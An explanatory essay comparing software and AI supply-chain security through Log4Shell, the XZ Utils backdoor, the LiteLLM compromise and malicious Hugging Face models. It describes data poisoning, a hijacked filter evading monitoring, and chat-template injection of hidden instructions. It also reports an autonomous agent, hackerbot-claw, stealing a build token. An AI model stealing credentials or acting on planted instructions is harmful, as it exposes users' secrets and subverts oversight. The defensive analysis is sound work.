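# Why the AI supply chain is harder to secure than the software supply chain

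## How a software product and an AI product are put together

The AI supply chain is all the datasets, models, programs, tools and services that go into an AI product before it reaches its user. The term comes from software engineering, where few developers write every part of a program themselves, so a flaw in one shared component reaches every product that contains it. Companies that build on AI face the same risk because they rarely train a model from scratch. They take a model from one organisation, data from another and software from thousands of strangers, then sell the result to customers who have never heard of most of these suppliers.

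Software engineers have spent decades developing ways to check the parts that go into a product, and researchers disagree about how well these methods work for AI. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta et al., 2024), a paper from Google, concludes that developers can treat models much like traditional software and extend the existing protections to cover them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) argues that those protections "do not transfer to AI systems". Judging between these views requires following both supply chains from raw material to user.

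Russ Cox, who led the development of the Go programming language for over a decade, separates attacks from vulnerabilities in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, and the Google team follows him. An attack is deliberate tampering with software before delivery. In 2018 researchers discovered that event-stream, a package on the JavaScript registry npm, contained disguised code written to steal bitcoin from wallets in one app, Copay. A vulnerability is an unintentional flaw that others can exploit. The Heartbleed bug of 2014, a coding mistake in the encryption library OpenSSL, let outsiders read pieces of a web server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys. Defending against attacks means proving that nobody altered the parts, while defending against vulnerabilities means knowing which parts a product contains and being able to replace a bad one quickly.

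### A small program

Suppose a developer writes a tool in Go that shrinks photographs. The source code sits in a version control system, which records every past state of the code and who changed what, so anyone on the project can compare two versions line by line or go back to an older one. Before a change goes in, a colleague reads it. This step, called code review, catches mistakes and makes it harder for a dishonest insider to add malicious code. Google requires it for all its production code, and its Binary Authorization for Borg system blocks software whose changes lack approval from more than one person.

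The tool has to read image files, and the developer uses somebody else's library for that. The library is a dependency, and the libraries it needs in turn are transitive dependencies. The developer pins all of them by recording their exact versions in a lockfile, so that later builds use the same versions. Somebody could still replace the file behind a version number, so package managers also record a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one byte changes. Go keeps a public database with the hash of every version of every public module. When somebody first requests a new version, the database fetches the code and stores its hash, and everybody who downloads that version afterward must get identical code. Cox notes that the database only ensures that a version's code cannot change later, since a malicious library gets a hash like any other.

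Next, in the build, a compiler turns the source code into a file that a computer can run. Cox counted 714 separate commands and 297 packages in the build of the go command, which uses no outside code. Kubelet, a component of the Kubernetes system for running software on clusters of machines, depends on 1,581 packages from 137 modules. Cox describes both programs as fairly small.

An attacker who controls the build machine can leave the source code clean and alter only the finished file. Reviewers for the US Air Force raised this concern in a 1974 report on the Multics operating system. The remedy is a reproducible build, which gives bit-for-bit the same output whenever anyone builds the same source, so an outsider can rebuild the program and compare the two files. This takes work, because the time of day or the name of the machine or of a temporary folder easily ends up in the output. Go's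 developers managed it, and the official Go toolchain now comes out identical whether it is built on Linux, Windows or a Mac.

The developer then uploads the tool to a package registry, where users download it. A digital signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. In 2015 some Chinese app developers downloaded Apple's programming tool Xcode from local file-sharing sites because they were faster. The copy they got had been altered to put malicious code into every app they built. Anyone who knows whose key to expect can detect such a copy by checking its signature. Developers skip signing when managing keys is tedious, so Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend Sigstore, a free service whose keys expire shortly after use.

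A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists a program's components. A scanner compares this list with a database of known flaws and reports any match. A match does not necessarily mean the program is in danger, because the program may never run the faulty part, and often no method can determine with certainty whether it does. Provenance records the source, tools and process used to produce a file. It is usually assessed against SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google derived from its internal system and gave to an industry foundation. Level 1 of SLSA's *Build* track requires only that provenance exist. Level 2 requires signed provenance from a hosted build service, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened build service, which protects against tampering during the build. Version 1.2 of SLSA also covers the history of the source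 code.

If somebody finds a flaw in the image library, its maintainers fix it, and the developer updates one line in the lockfile, rebuilds and publishes. By Cox's standard, a well-run project gets a patched version to users within hours or days.

### A customer-service assistant

Fin is an AI assistant that answers customers' questions on behalf of businesses. Its maker, formerly called Intercom, has more than 30,000 business customers, and Salesforce (2026) completed its purchase of the company on 10 September. Intercom says that it bases all its current models for Fin on open-weight models, whose trained numbers anyone can download, and that it trains and hosts its versions within its own Amazon cloud infrastructure. VentureBeat reported that Intercom declined to name the open-weight model behind Fin Apex. A business that buys Fin therefore cannot trace the chain further up than Intercom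 from public information.

The example for the upstream half has to be a different model, Open-1B, a small language model from the company Gensyn that has no connection with Fin. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) published its data, code and training history along with the model.

Its raw material was 332.2 million documents, about 240 million of them web pages from a public collection named DCLM-Baseline. The rest came from three other collections, which held educational web pages, program code, and scientific and mathematical texts. Other groups had assembled all four, and the scientific collection itself combines three older ones, so data has transitive dependencies too. Donaghy and colleagues mostly trusted those groups' filtering, but they also dropped empty documents, set a minimum score for the educational pages, and limited the code to permissively licensed files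 of modest size.

Then came pretraining. A language model is in effect a very large formula. Its designers choose the formula's structure, and training sets the numbers in it, called weights. Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights, which start out random. At each step the computers feed the model several million tokens (words or pieces of words), measure how badly it predicts each next token, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Open-1B went through 80,957 such steps in about a month on 48 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Nobody wrote the resulting numbers or can read them the way a programmer reads code. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish "symbolic" artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, from "trained" artifacts, such as weights. A person can work out how a symbolic artifact behaves from its contents, but not how a trained one does.

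Pretraining gives a model a general command of language. A developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller dataset to make it good at one job. Intercom used years of its own customer-service data for this, and says it removes names and other identifiers before any training. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* describes pretraining as "a commodity of sorts". That view is risky for security, though it may make business sense, because flaws from pretraining can remain in the weights that a developer fine-tunes.

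Developers can make derivative models by fine-tuning a model, merging several models by averaging their weights, or distilling a large model, which means training a smaller one to imitate its answers. One popular form of fine-tuning saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on file called an adapter. An adapter works properly only with the exact model it was trained on, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no package manager records or enforces that pairing.

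Before release, developers often compress the model by storing each weight with fewer digits, so that it runs faster on cheaper machines. Chaudhuri and colleagues considered the lost precision too small to cause wrong predictions. Cesarano and Monperrus disagree, saying that compression can measurably reduce accuracy on tasks that need exact numerical reasoning. They add that people still call the compressed file by the original model's name. The shared name matters more to a buyer, who may have read test results for one file and installed the other.

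Open-weight models are usually distributed through a model hub such as Hugging Face, which does for models roughly what a registry does for programs. The uploader may not be the one who trained the model. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their models, but at the time of the Google paper few did. Companies that run downloaded models also take on work, such as guardrails and monitoring, that the seller of a closed model would do for them, according to a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

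The application comes last. When a user asks a question, Fin retrieves and ranks relevant help content, and the Apex 2.0 model applies the client company's policies and either answers or decides that the question needs a human. Such assistants generally also filter inputs and outputs. The user sees one chat window, but each of these parts has its own suppliers and updates. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an attacker who took over a filter could switch it off for selected users while the monitoring showed nothing unusual. Different teams typically handle pretraining, fine-tuning and deployment, and the model is kept in separate storage between these stages.

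All of this runs on ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a plausible AI system from 48 open-source projects and traced their dependencies. The projects list 4,664 direct dependencies, which expand to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. For every line in the chosen projects, nearly four more come from dependencies. The true figure is probably higher, because they did not trace the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components. An AI product therefore has all the problems of the software supply chain, as well as those that come from data and weights.

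### The two chains side by side

Chaudhuri and colleagues compare the two supply chains by treating training as the build step. The datasets, model code and training framework then correspond to sources and dependencies, and the trained model corresponds to the package.

| Link | Photograph tool | AI assistant | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Code that people wrote | Datasets, plus the code that defines the model | Most authors of the data never meant to contribute |
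| Dependencies | Libraries pinned to exact versions | Others' datasets, a pretrained model, a training framework | The maker may not name them |
| Build | Compiling | Pretraining, then fine-tuning and compression | Several builds, often by different organisations |
| Package | A program file | Weights, plus the code to run them | Nobody can read the weights |
| Registry | Package registry | Model hub | Signing is less common |
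| Checks before release | Automated tests | Benchmarks and human ratings | They sample a tiny share of possible inputs |
| Finished product | The tool itself | Model, prompts, retrieved documents, filters, tools | Parts can change while the model stays the same |

The AI supply chain has both attacks and vulnerabilities. Someone may plant harmful text in the training data, which is called data poisoning, or a bug in the training framework may accidentally distort the weights. But intent is much harder to establish than in software. Researchers could tell that event-stream was an attack because its hidden code targeted Copay. A model that behaves strangely has no such code to inspect, and the cause may be sabotage or just bad data.

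Chaudhuri and colleagues also name four ways in which AI development differs from ordinary software development: version control for data is weak, datasets are too large for people to review, developers do not fully script their training, and training runs are long and expensive. These claims describe how people worked in 2024 and can be tested against incidents and experiments. Two and a half years later, some hold up better than others.

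Version control for datasets is still commonly weak. A dataset can change through cleaning, copying or additions while its version number stays the same, and Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same but also different*, repeated the complaint for Google Cloud eighteen months after the original paper. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS can freeze a dataset at a given state, so a team that controls its own data no longer faces a technical obstacle. These tools cannot help when an outside source changes its data unannounced. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) records that practitioners at an industry meeting in September 2025 were still discussing how to extend SLSA to datasets and fine-tuning, and *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a single framework for both software and AI provenance as an open challenge. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) would at least list the datasets. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence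 and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, issued jointly with agencies from several other countries, tells organisations to require one.

Training sets are too large for people to read in full. A person who spent one second on each of Open-1B's documents, day and night, would need ten and a half years, and Open-1B is a very small model. OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, was trained on ten times as much text. Automatic filters check the text instead, mainly for low quality and duplicates. No company reads the 392 million lines of code under its AI system either, but somebody wrote each line as code, and in a well-run project a second person looked at it. Neither is true of most web pages in a training set.

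Later work has changed the assessment of unscripted training the most. Google's paper described training as a series of improvised steps that no central configuration records, and called reproducible builds "much more difficult to achieve" for models. Part of the difficulty is that computers round after every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. In standard double precision, for example, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, while 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0. GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, and over a long run the tiny differences grow until two runs of the same recipe end with different weights. In April 2026 Cesarano and Monperrus called training "inherently non-reproducible". In June *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) called bit-exact reproducibility "a tractable engineering problem", on evidence that came largely from running finished models and from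 reinforcement learning. In September Open-1B showed that pretraining can also be reproduced exactly, at least at small scale, so "inherently" is too strong. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum and every document, published a hash for each step, and released a tool that lets anyone replay a single step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit.

On the same 48 GPUs, the reproducible code ran about five times slower than standard code. The team could train on only a tenth of OLMo 2 1B's training text, and the model averaged 50.1 on ten language tasks, against 61.5 for OLMo. No single auditor can replay the whole run, so the scheme needs many volunteers, each checking some of the steps. It also depends on Gensyn's proprietary library of operations. A successful replay proves only that the declared data produced the weights. If that data contains something harmful,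 the replay will reproduce it, just as a reproducible build reproduces a bug. Fin's unnamed base model is closer to the ordinary case, in which the buyer has no way to check how the model was trained.

Training runs are still usually long and expensive, and making them reproducible makes them longer. Open-1B, which is very small by current standards, took 29.5 days to train, including stops to fix engineering problems. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that because restarting is so expensive, many training libraries let developers feed new data or code into a run in progress, which gives an attacker more places to get in. This expense also makes AI models harder to repair than software. The maker of the photograph tool can replace a bad library and rebuild the same day. A company that finds a bad document in its training data after the run has ended must either train again or fine-tune the finished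 model and hope that this removes the effect, since nobody can confirm it by inspecting the weights.

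## Log4Shell, XZ Utils and LiteLLM: failures in ordinary software and their repair

The maker of the photograph tool could replace a bad library within a day because somebody had already found the flaw, fixed it and told users which version to install. Real incidents rarely go so smoothly. This section compares them by asking how people found the fault, whether they could explain it, whether they could list the affected users, and whether they could remove it. The same questions apply to datasets and trained models, so the answers for ordinary software serve as a baseline.

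### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to keep logs, which record events such as errors and login attempts. A feature added in 2013 treated certain text in a log message as an instruction to look something up, sometimes on another computer. Programs often log text that strangers have typed, such as usernames, so an outsider could enter a specially worded username that made the program fetch code from the outsider's server and run it. The developers who added the feature meant no harm, so by Cox's distinction the flaw, soon nicknamed Log4Shell, is a vulnerability rather than an attack.

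A researcher at Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell in November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. Apache released a patch in December and then several more, because the first did not fix every vulnerability. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, all versions from 2.17.1 onward are free of Log4Shell and related flaws. The flaw was easy to explain because Log4j's code is public and engineers could point to the lines responsible.

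Listing the affected users was much harder. In December 2021, Google's Open Source Insights team, which maps how public packages depend on one another, found that more than 35,000 packages on Maven Central, the main registry for Java, relied on the vulnerable code. These made up over 8% of the registry. For more than 80% of them, the flaw was more than one level down the chain of dependencies, commonly five, so a company could be running Log4j without any of its developers having chosen it. A registry also has no record of who runs the programs built from its packages. Some vendors had copied Log4j into their own files, where a scanner that reads only the declared dependencies would miss it.

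Those levels also explain why the repair took so long. Suppose an online shop uses a payment library, which uses a networking library, which uses Log4j. A Java package usually specifies one version of each library it needs, so when Apache published the fixed Log4j, the networking library still specified the old one. Its maintainers had to publish a new release, and the payment library's maintainers had to adopt that release, before the shop could get the fix through a normal update. If the maintainers at any level had lost interest, the fix stopped there. The shop's developers could override the version themselves, but they first had to know that their program included Log4j, and then test whether the payment and networking libraries still worked.

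Five years later, vulnerable copies are still in circulation. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, found in 2022 that 40% of Log4j downloads were of vulnerable versions. SC Media reported that the share was 13% almost three years after the flaw's discovery. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* again puts it at roughly 13% for 2025, or about 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads. Sonatype later put that year's vulnerable downloads at 42 million.

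Downloads are a poor measure of copies in use. An automated build may fetch the same old file every night, while a program installed in 2020 may never download anything again. The best figure for programs in use is from the security company Veracode in December 2023. According to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*, Veracode examined more than 38,000 applications at nearly 3,900 organisations and found that 2.8% of the applications, roughly 1,100, used Log4j versions with the original flaw. ITPro describes all 3,900 organisations as vulnerable, but that number appears to be Veracode's whole sample. Another 32% of the applications used Log4j 1.x, which its maintainers deprecated in 2015.

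Removing Log4Shell from a program is simple, because updating to a fixed version of Log4j eliminates the flaw and a scanner can confirm it. The flaw persists mostly because of neglect. SC Media's *Widespread Log4Shell compromise lingers, report finds* lists "set-and-forget dependencies" and blind spots about indirect dependencies among the causes, and adds that nearly 95% of the flawed open-source components downloaded already had a fix.

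### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools included in most Linux systems. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful changes. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, complained that Collin worked too slowly, and Tan gradually became a co-maintainer who could publish releases. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name Jia Tan.

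In February 2024 Tan published version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor in two pieces. The malicious code was inside compressed files that looked like test data. Decompression software is tested on damaged files, so reviewers did not expect to be able to read these files. An altered build script unpacked the code and added it to the finished library. That script was in the release archive, the bundle of source files that Linux distributions download and build from, but not in the project's public version control system. Release archives for projects of this kind normally include some generated files that version control lacks, so the mismatch looked routine.

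The build script also added the code only on machines that seemed to be building packages for common Linux distributions. On some of those distributions, OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins, indirectly loads the XZ library. There, the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands on the machine by attempting a login with data that only that person could produce. A reproducible build would not have exposed the backdoor, because everyone who built from the same archive would have got the same backdoored file.

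Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the XZ backdoor while measuring the database's speed. He was trying to reduce other activity on the machine when he noticed that failed logins were using a surprising amount of processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of about 0.3. Freund traced the extra time to the XZ library, remembered some odd warnings from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier, and compared the release archive with the version control system. He described the backdoor on the oss-security mailing list on 29 March 2024, 34 days after it was first released.

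The comparison worked because both copies were text that should have matched, so the extra lines stood out as soon as someone looked. Those lines led to the test files, from which other researchers could extract and analyze the hidden code. Finding the affected users was also fairly easy. Only versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained the complete backdoor, each distribution knew which versions it had shipped, and anyone could check a machine with a single command. The bad versions had mostly reached test and early-access editions, such as Debian's testing and unstable branches, but not yet Debian's stable release.

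Distributions then went back to an older version. Debian republished version 5.4.5 as "5.6.1+really5.4.5" because package managers normally install only versions with a higher number than the current one. Going back was easy because distributions still had the old source and hardly any software yet needed the new features. However, 5.4.5 still contained some of the hundreds of earlier changes Tan had made, and the Debian developer Joey Hess argued for returning to a version from before Tan's involvement. Each change was recorded under Tan's name, so people could read them one by one. Collin did so and released a cleaned version, 5.6.2, in May.

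### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free Python package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models through one interface. People install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). A program that uses LiteLLM usually holds the keys to its owner's accounts with those companies, which makes the package an attractive target.

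The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free security scanner from the company Aqua Security that LiteLLM's developers ran on their code. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) recounts how an autonomous agent known as hackerbot-claw took an access token from Trivy's build system in late February 2026. Aqua replaced its credentials, but some access survived, and on 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used it to publish a malicious version of Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the chief executive and chief technology officer of LiteLLM's maker, names three causes of the compromise. LiteLLM's build system did not pin Trivy to a known version, all its steps ran in one shared environment, and that environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases, which the malicious scanner could read.

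At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI, and thirteen minutes later they uploaded version 1.82.8. Both versions searched the computer for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy component, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, including during installation, even if no program used LiteLLM.

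Accounts differ on how these versions reached the registry. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the case as an example of a legitimate build system producing a malicious file and signing it as genuine, and the security company CloudSEK (2026) also describes a poisoned build. But LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the initial evidence pointed to a direct upload that bypassed the build system, and LWN reports that the attackers used a developer's stolen PyPI credentials. The direct upload is better supported, because neither release had a counterpart in LiteLLM's public code repository. The difference matters for defence because stolen long-lived passwords would not have been enough for a direct upload if LiteLLM had relied on Trusted Publishers, a free PyPI feature that ties uploads to a project's own build process.

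A bug in the malware exposed the attack. An engineer at FutureSearch, an AI research company, had a plug-in for the code editor Cursor that depended on LiteLLM. The malicious code started a new copy of Python, which ran the same code and started another copy, and so on until the machine crashed. The engineer traced the crash with the help of Claude Code. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), published the same day, describes what the code did at each stage. Bots buried the warning thread on GitHub under hundreds of spam comments, and LWN reports that at one point people were advised to follow the discussion on Hacker News instead.

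PyPI and FutureSearch disagree about how long the packages were available. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes before PyPI blocked the versions, and LiteLLM also gives about 40 minutes. PyPI reports that the packages were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and downloaded more than 119,000 times. The longer figure seems more reliable because PyPI runs the registry and, by its timeline, the first warning arrived only after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations were unpinned and took the newest version.

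FutureSearch took a day to list the packages at risk. It found 2,337 packages on PyPI that directly depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions to be installed. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the software with pinned dependencies, were safe.

Nobody has a comparable list of the companies affected. CloudSEK obtained records of stolen data and counted more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines as potentially exposed, but warns that these are not confirmed victims. Most of the exposure must have come from earlier stages of the campaign, chiefly Trivy, although headlines attributed the figures to LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the organisations and found that data collection had begun before 24 March for 95% of them. Both companies sell security services, but SOCRadar's finding is more credible because it makes the LiteLLM incident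 look smaller.

The best-known downstream victim is Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data. In The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, the company says it was one of thousands of firms affected. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers and cites unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed some customers' datasets and details of secret projects. The attack had spread from a compromised security scanner, through a Python package, to a supplier of AI training data.

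PyPI and LiteLLM had deleted both versions by 16:00 UTC on the day of the attack, and LiteLLM published a clean release, 1.83.0, on 30 March. Its team also compared earlier releases with their source code and found that they matched. Deleting a package does not cancel a copied password, so each affected company had to replace every secret the malware could have read. In July the FBI warned that criminals would probably use the credentials long after the original break-ins. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Australian police announced on 27 August the arrest of two men they believe belong to TeamPCP. According to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* (2026), the police estimate that the whole campaign led to the theft of more than 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data.

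### The software under an AI product

LiteLLM is one component among thousands. Cesarano and Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, chose 48 open-source projects for their reference system. They divided an AI system into roles, such as storing models or scheduling training, and used a large language model to suggest projects for each role. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI company's engineering blog, documented its use in production. Then they made sure that every role had at least one project and pinned each project to a specific version.

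The 48 projects themselves contain 82.6 million of the system's roughly 392 million lines of code. Of these, 51 million belong to general infrastructure, such as container systems and monitoring, that a bank or an airline might also run. Most of the software risk in an AI product is therefore ordinary software risk. Trivy, for example, is not specific to AI.

The total is an order-of-magnitude estimate. There may be nobody who runs this exact combination, and a language model's suggestions probably favour well-known projects. A company that rents a model through an online service runs much less of this software itself, though its provider has to run something similar. But the dependency map shows only the links that package managers can resolve, so it omits dependencies such as a GPU driver that loads while a program runs.

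Fewer dependencies do reduce exposure. On 11 May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, including the official Python package of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected this time because it sends requests to Mistral's service directly instead of installing Mistral's package.

### What "securable" means in practice

Engineers could identify the code responsible for each of these faults, the versions that contained it and the replacement that removed it, and users could check which version they had. Software can be secured in the sense that someone who does the work can reliably find out whether a machine is affected and completely repair the software, though not necessarily the damage already done.

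Detection is the weakest part. Log4j's dangerous feature was in public code for eight years before anyone reported it. Freund and the FutureSearch engineer caught the XZ Utils and LiteLLM backdoors because the attackers' code was clumsy. A backdoor that used no noticeable extra time or memory might have survived much longer, and nobody knows how many such backdoors remain undetected.

Even good practice involves a trade-off between installing updates quickly and installing them cautiously. Log4Shell lingered partly because Java packages specified fixed versions of the software they relied on, so they did not pick up the patch automatically. The malicious LiteLLM releases spread because most packages that use LiteLLM accept newer versions automatically. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that ignores any release younger than, say, three days, with an exception for security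 fixes. A three-day wait would have protected users from both bad LiteLLM releases, but not from the XZ Utils backdoor, which went unnoticed for more than a month. A cooldown also depends on somebody else finding the problem. Ordinary users who installed the bad LiteLLM releases straight away did much of the detection, so if everyone waited, detection would depend on the researchers who scan new packages.

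Many organisations fail to fix even known flaws. In Datadog's *State of DevSecOps*, 87% of organisations were running at least one service with a known exploitable vulnerability, and 40% of all services had one. Datadog sells monitoring and security tools, so it has an interest in high numbers, but they are consistent with Sonatype's data from Maven Central, where roughly one in eight Log4j downloads still contains a flaw that Apache fixed in 2021.

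## Malicious files on Hugging Face: when loading a model runs code

The XZ Utils and LiteLLM attackers hid harmful code among other code. A downloaded model can also carry harmful instructions, though it looks safer because its weights are only numbers, which cannot open a network connection or read a password. Running the model also requires a file format that specifies how to arrange the weights, a program that describes the model's structure, and a template that turns a conversation into the model's input text. Attackers on Hugging Face have used all three to get such instructions onto other people's machines.

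### Pickle files

For years, people usually saved models in Python using a format called pickle, which the popular training framework PyTorch also uses inside its own files. Pickle can save almost any object in a program's memory by storing a series of steps for rebuilding it, and a step may call a Python function. For a model, the steps should create tables of the right size and fill them with weights. But the format does not limit which functions a file can call, so an attacker can add a step that starts another program. Python runs that step while loading the model, and the model may still work normally afterward.

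In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* that about 100 models on Hugging Face carried harmful payloads of this kind. Most were PyTorch files. One, from a user called baller423, opened a reverse shell, which lets a remote computer control the victim's machine. JFrog connected a decoy machine full of fake secrets to the attacker's server, but received no commands before the connection closed a day later. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and the page of a similar model warned people not to download it, so the uploaders may have been researchers. JFrog wrote that most such payloads were researchers' experiments, and told Ars Technica for *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024) that ten of the models were "truly malicious".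 Ten is therefore a better figure than 100 for the number of attacks.

Hugging Face was already scanning pickle files at the time, but it only labelled suspicious ones as unsafe and left them available for download. In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described a model that searched the user's machine for sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged it, but anyone could still download it.

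Scanners also miss some malicious models. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two that Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had passed. The attackers had put the harmful code near the start of the file and damaged what came after it. Python runs the steps in order, so it ran the harmful code before reaching the damage, whereas Picklescan reported an error but no danger. The models had apparently been online for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). Hugging Face removed them within a day of hearing about them and improved the scanner. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes another case, in which the attacker used an old PyTorch archive format. The model was downloaded 108 times in three days, and every scanner either found no problem or had not yet checked it.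 Its size alone showed that it was fake, because the file was about 10 kilobytes and even the smallest real Qwen2 model takes up hundreds of megabytes.

Developers can protect themselves better by using a format that cannot call functions than by trying to recognise bad pickles. Hugging Face developed safetensors for this purpose. A safetensors file starts with a list of the tables it contains, with the size and position of each, and the rest is numbers. The file gives the loader no instructions to run, and the loader rejects any file with bytes that the list does not account for. PyTorch still uses pickle, but since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loader by default accepts only the functions needed to rebuild weights. Both methods also stop attacks that nobody has seen before. In this one respect a model is easier to secure than a software package, because a file of weights, unlike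 a package, does not have to contain code.

### Code that comes with the model

A model's weights work only with the architecture they were trained in. Hugging Face's libraries include code for common architectures, but a model with a new design needs its own, so its developers upload Python files alongside the weights. Safetensors can't protect users from malicious code in these files, because the files are meant to run. The libraries therefore stop with an error when a model needs custom code, unless the user has turned on a setting called trust_remote_code. The error message links to the code so that the user can read it first, but users who just want the model to work may skip this step.

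Attackers can also ask people to run malicious code themselves. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes malware that researchers found in an imitation of it on 7 May. The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. The script displayed fake training output while a function named to look like an integrity check fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows that command led to a program that stole passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The command was never in the repository, so the attackers could change it at any time, and scanning the repository would not have shown what it did.

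The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that matched one of two auto-generated patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. Nobody has published how many people ran the script. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found nearly the same script in six repositories that another account had uploaded two weeks earlier, and a possible link to a malware campaign on npm.

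The trust_remote_code setting can also fail. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, is downloaded about seven million times a month. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) showed that older versions could run a model's custom code even if the user had never agreed to it. The library first downloaded the configuration file and checked whether the model needed custom code. If not, it downloaded everything else in a second request and loaded what it found without checking again. This was a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because an attacker could pass the check with a harmless configuration and then switch to a harmful one before the second request.

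The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests, which is too short to target a particular user. The owner of a popular model could still catch some users by repeatedly making and undoing the switch. The attack worked only on a first or forced download, since later loads used the copy on the user's machine. It also required the user to request the latest version, which is the default. With a pinned version, both requests return the same files.

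The other flaws did not depend on timing. In one, the check and the loader used different rules to decide whether a repository contained custom code, so the loader ran a file that the check missed. Another researcher found that the library did not check code from a second repository or from a folder already on the user's computer.

Zaban and Shani reported their two flaws on 19 March 2026, and on 30 April Hugging Face released Diffusers 0.38.0, which performs the check when the code loads. The official record of the timing flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), lists no exploitation beyond a proof of concept. Like Log4Shell, the Diffusers flaws were an ordinary software problem that an update could fix, and a user can tell from the version number whether a machine is affected. Zaban and Shani found a similar weakness in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, where an author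 can change the code just after the user has agreed to run it. The library prints a warning but still runs the new code. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem.

### Chat templates

A language model reads one continuous text, so the software that runs it has to join the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers, and mark where each begins. It does this with a chat template, a small program in the Jinja2 language that runs before every reply. GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, stores the template inside the model file. Safetensors models usually keep it in a separate file.

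Many programs run the template in a restricted environment that has no access to the rest of the computer. An attacker can still use the template to add text to the conversation that the user never sees and the model treats as an instruction. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* reports tests of this attack with 18 models and four programs for running them. In one example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become, the clean model correctly answered a priest, while the altered one answered "a medical doctor". The altered files passed every automated scan on Hugging Face.

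Attackers have used this method in real attacks. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones from two accounts. The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by the next day. The title calls these downloads victims, but the text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected.

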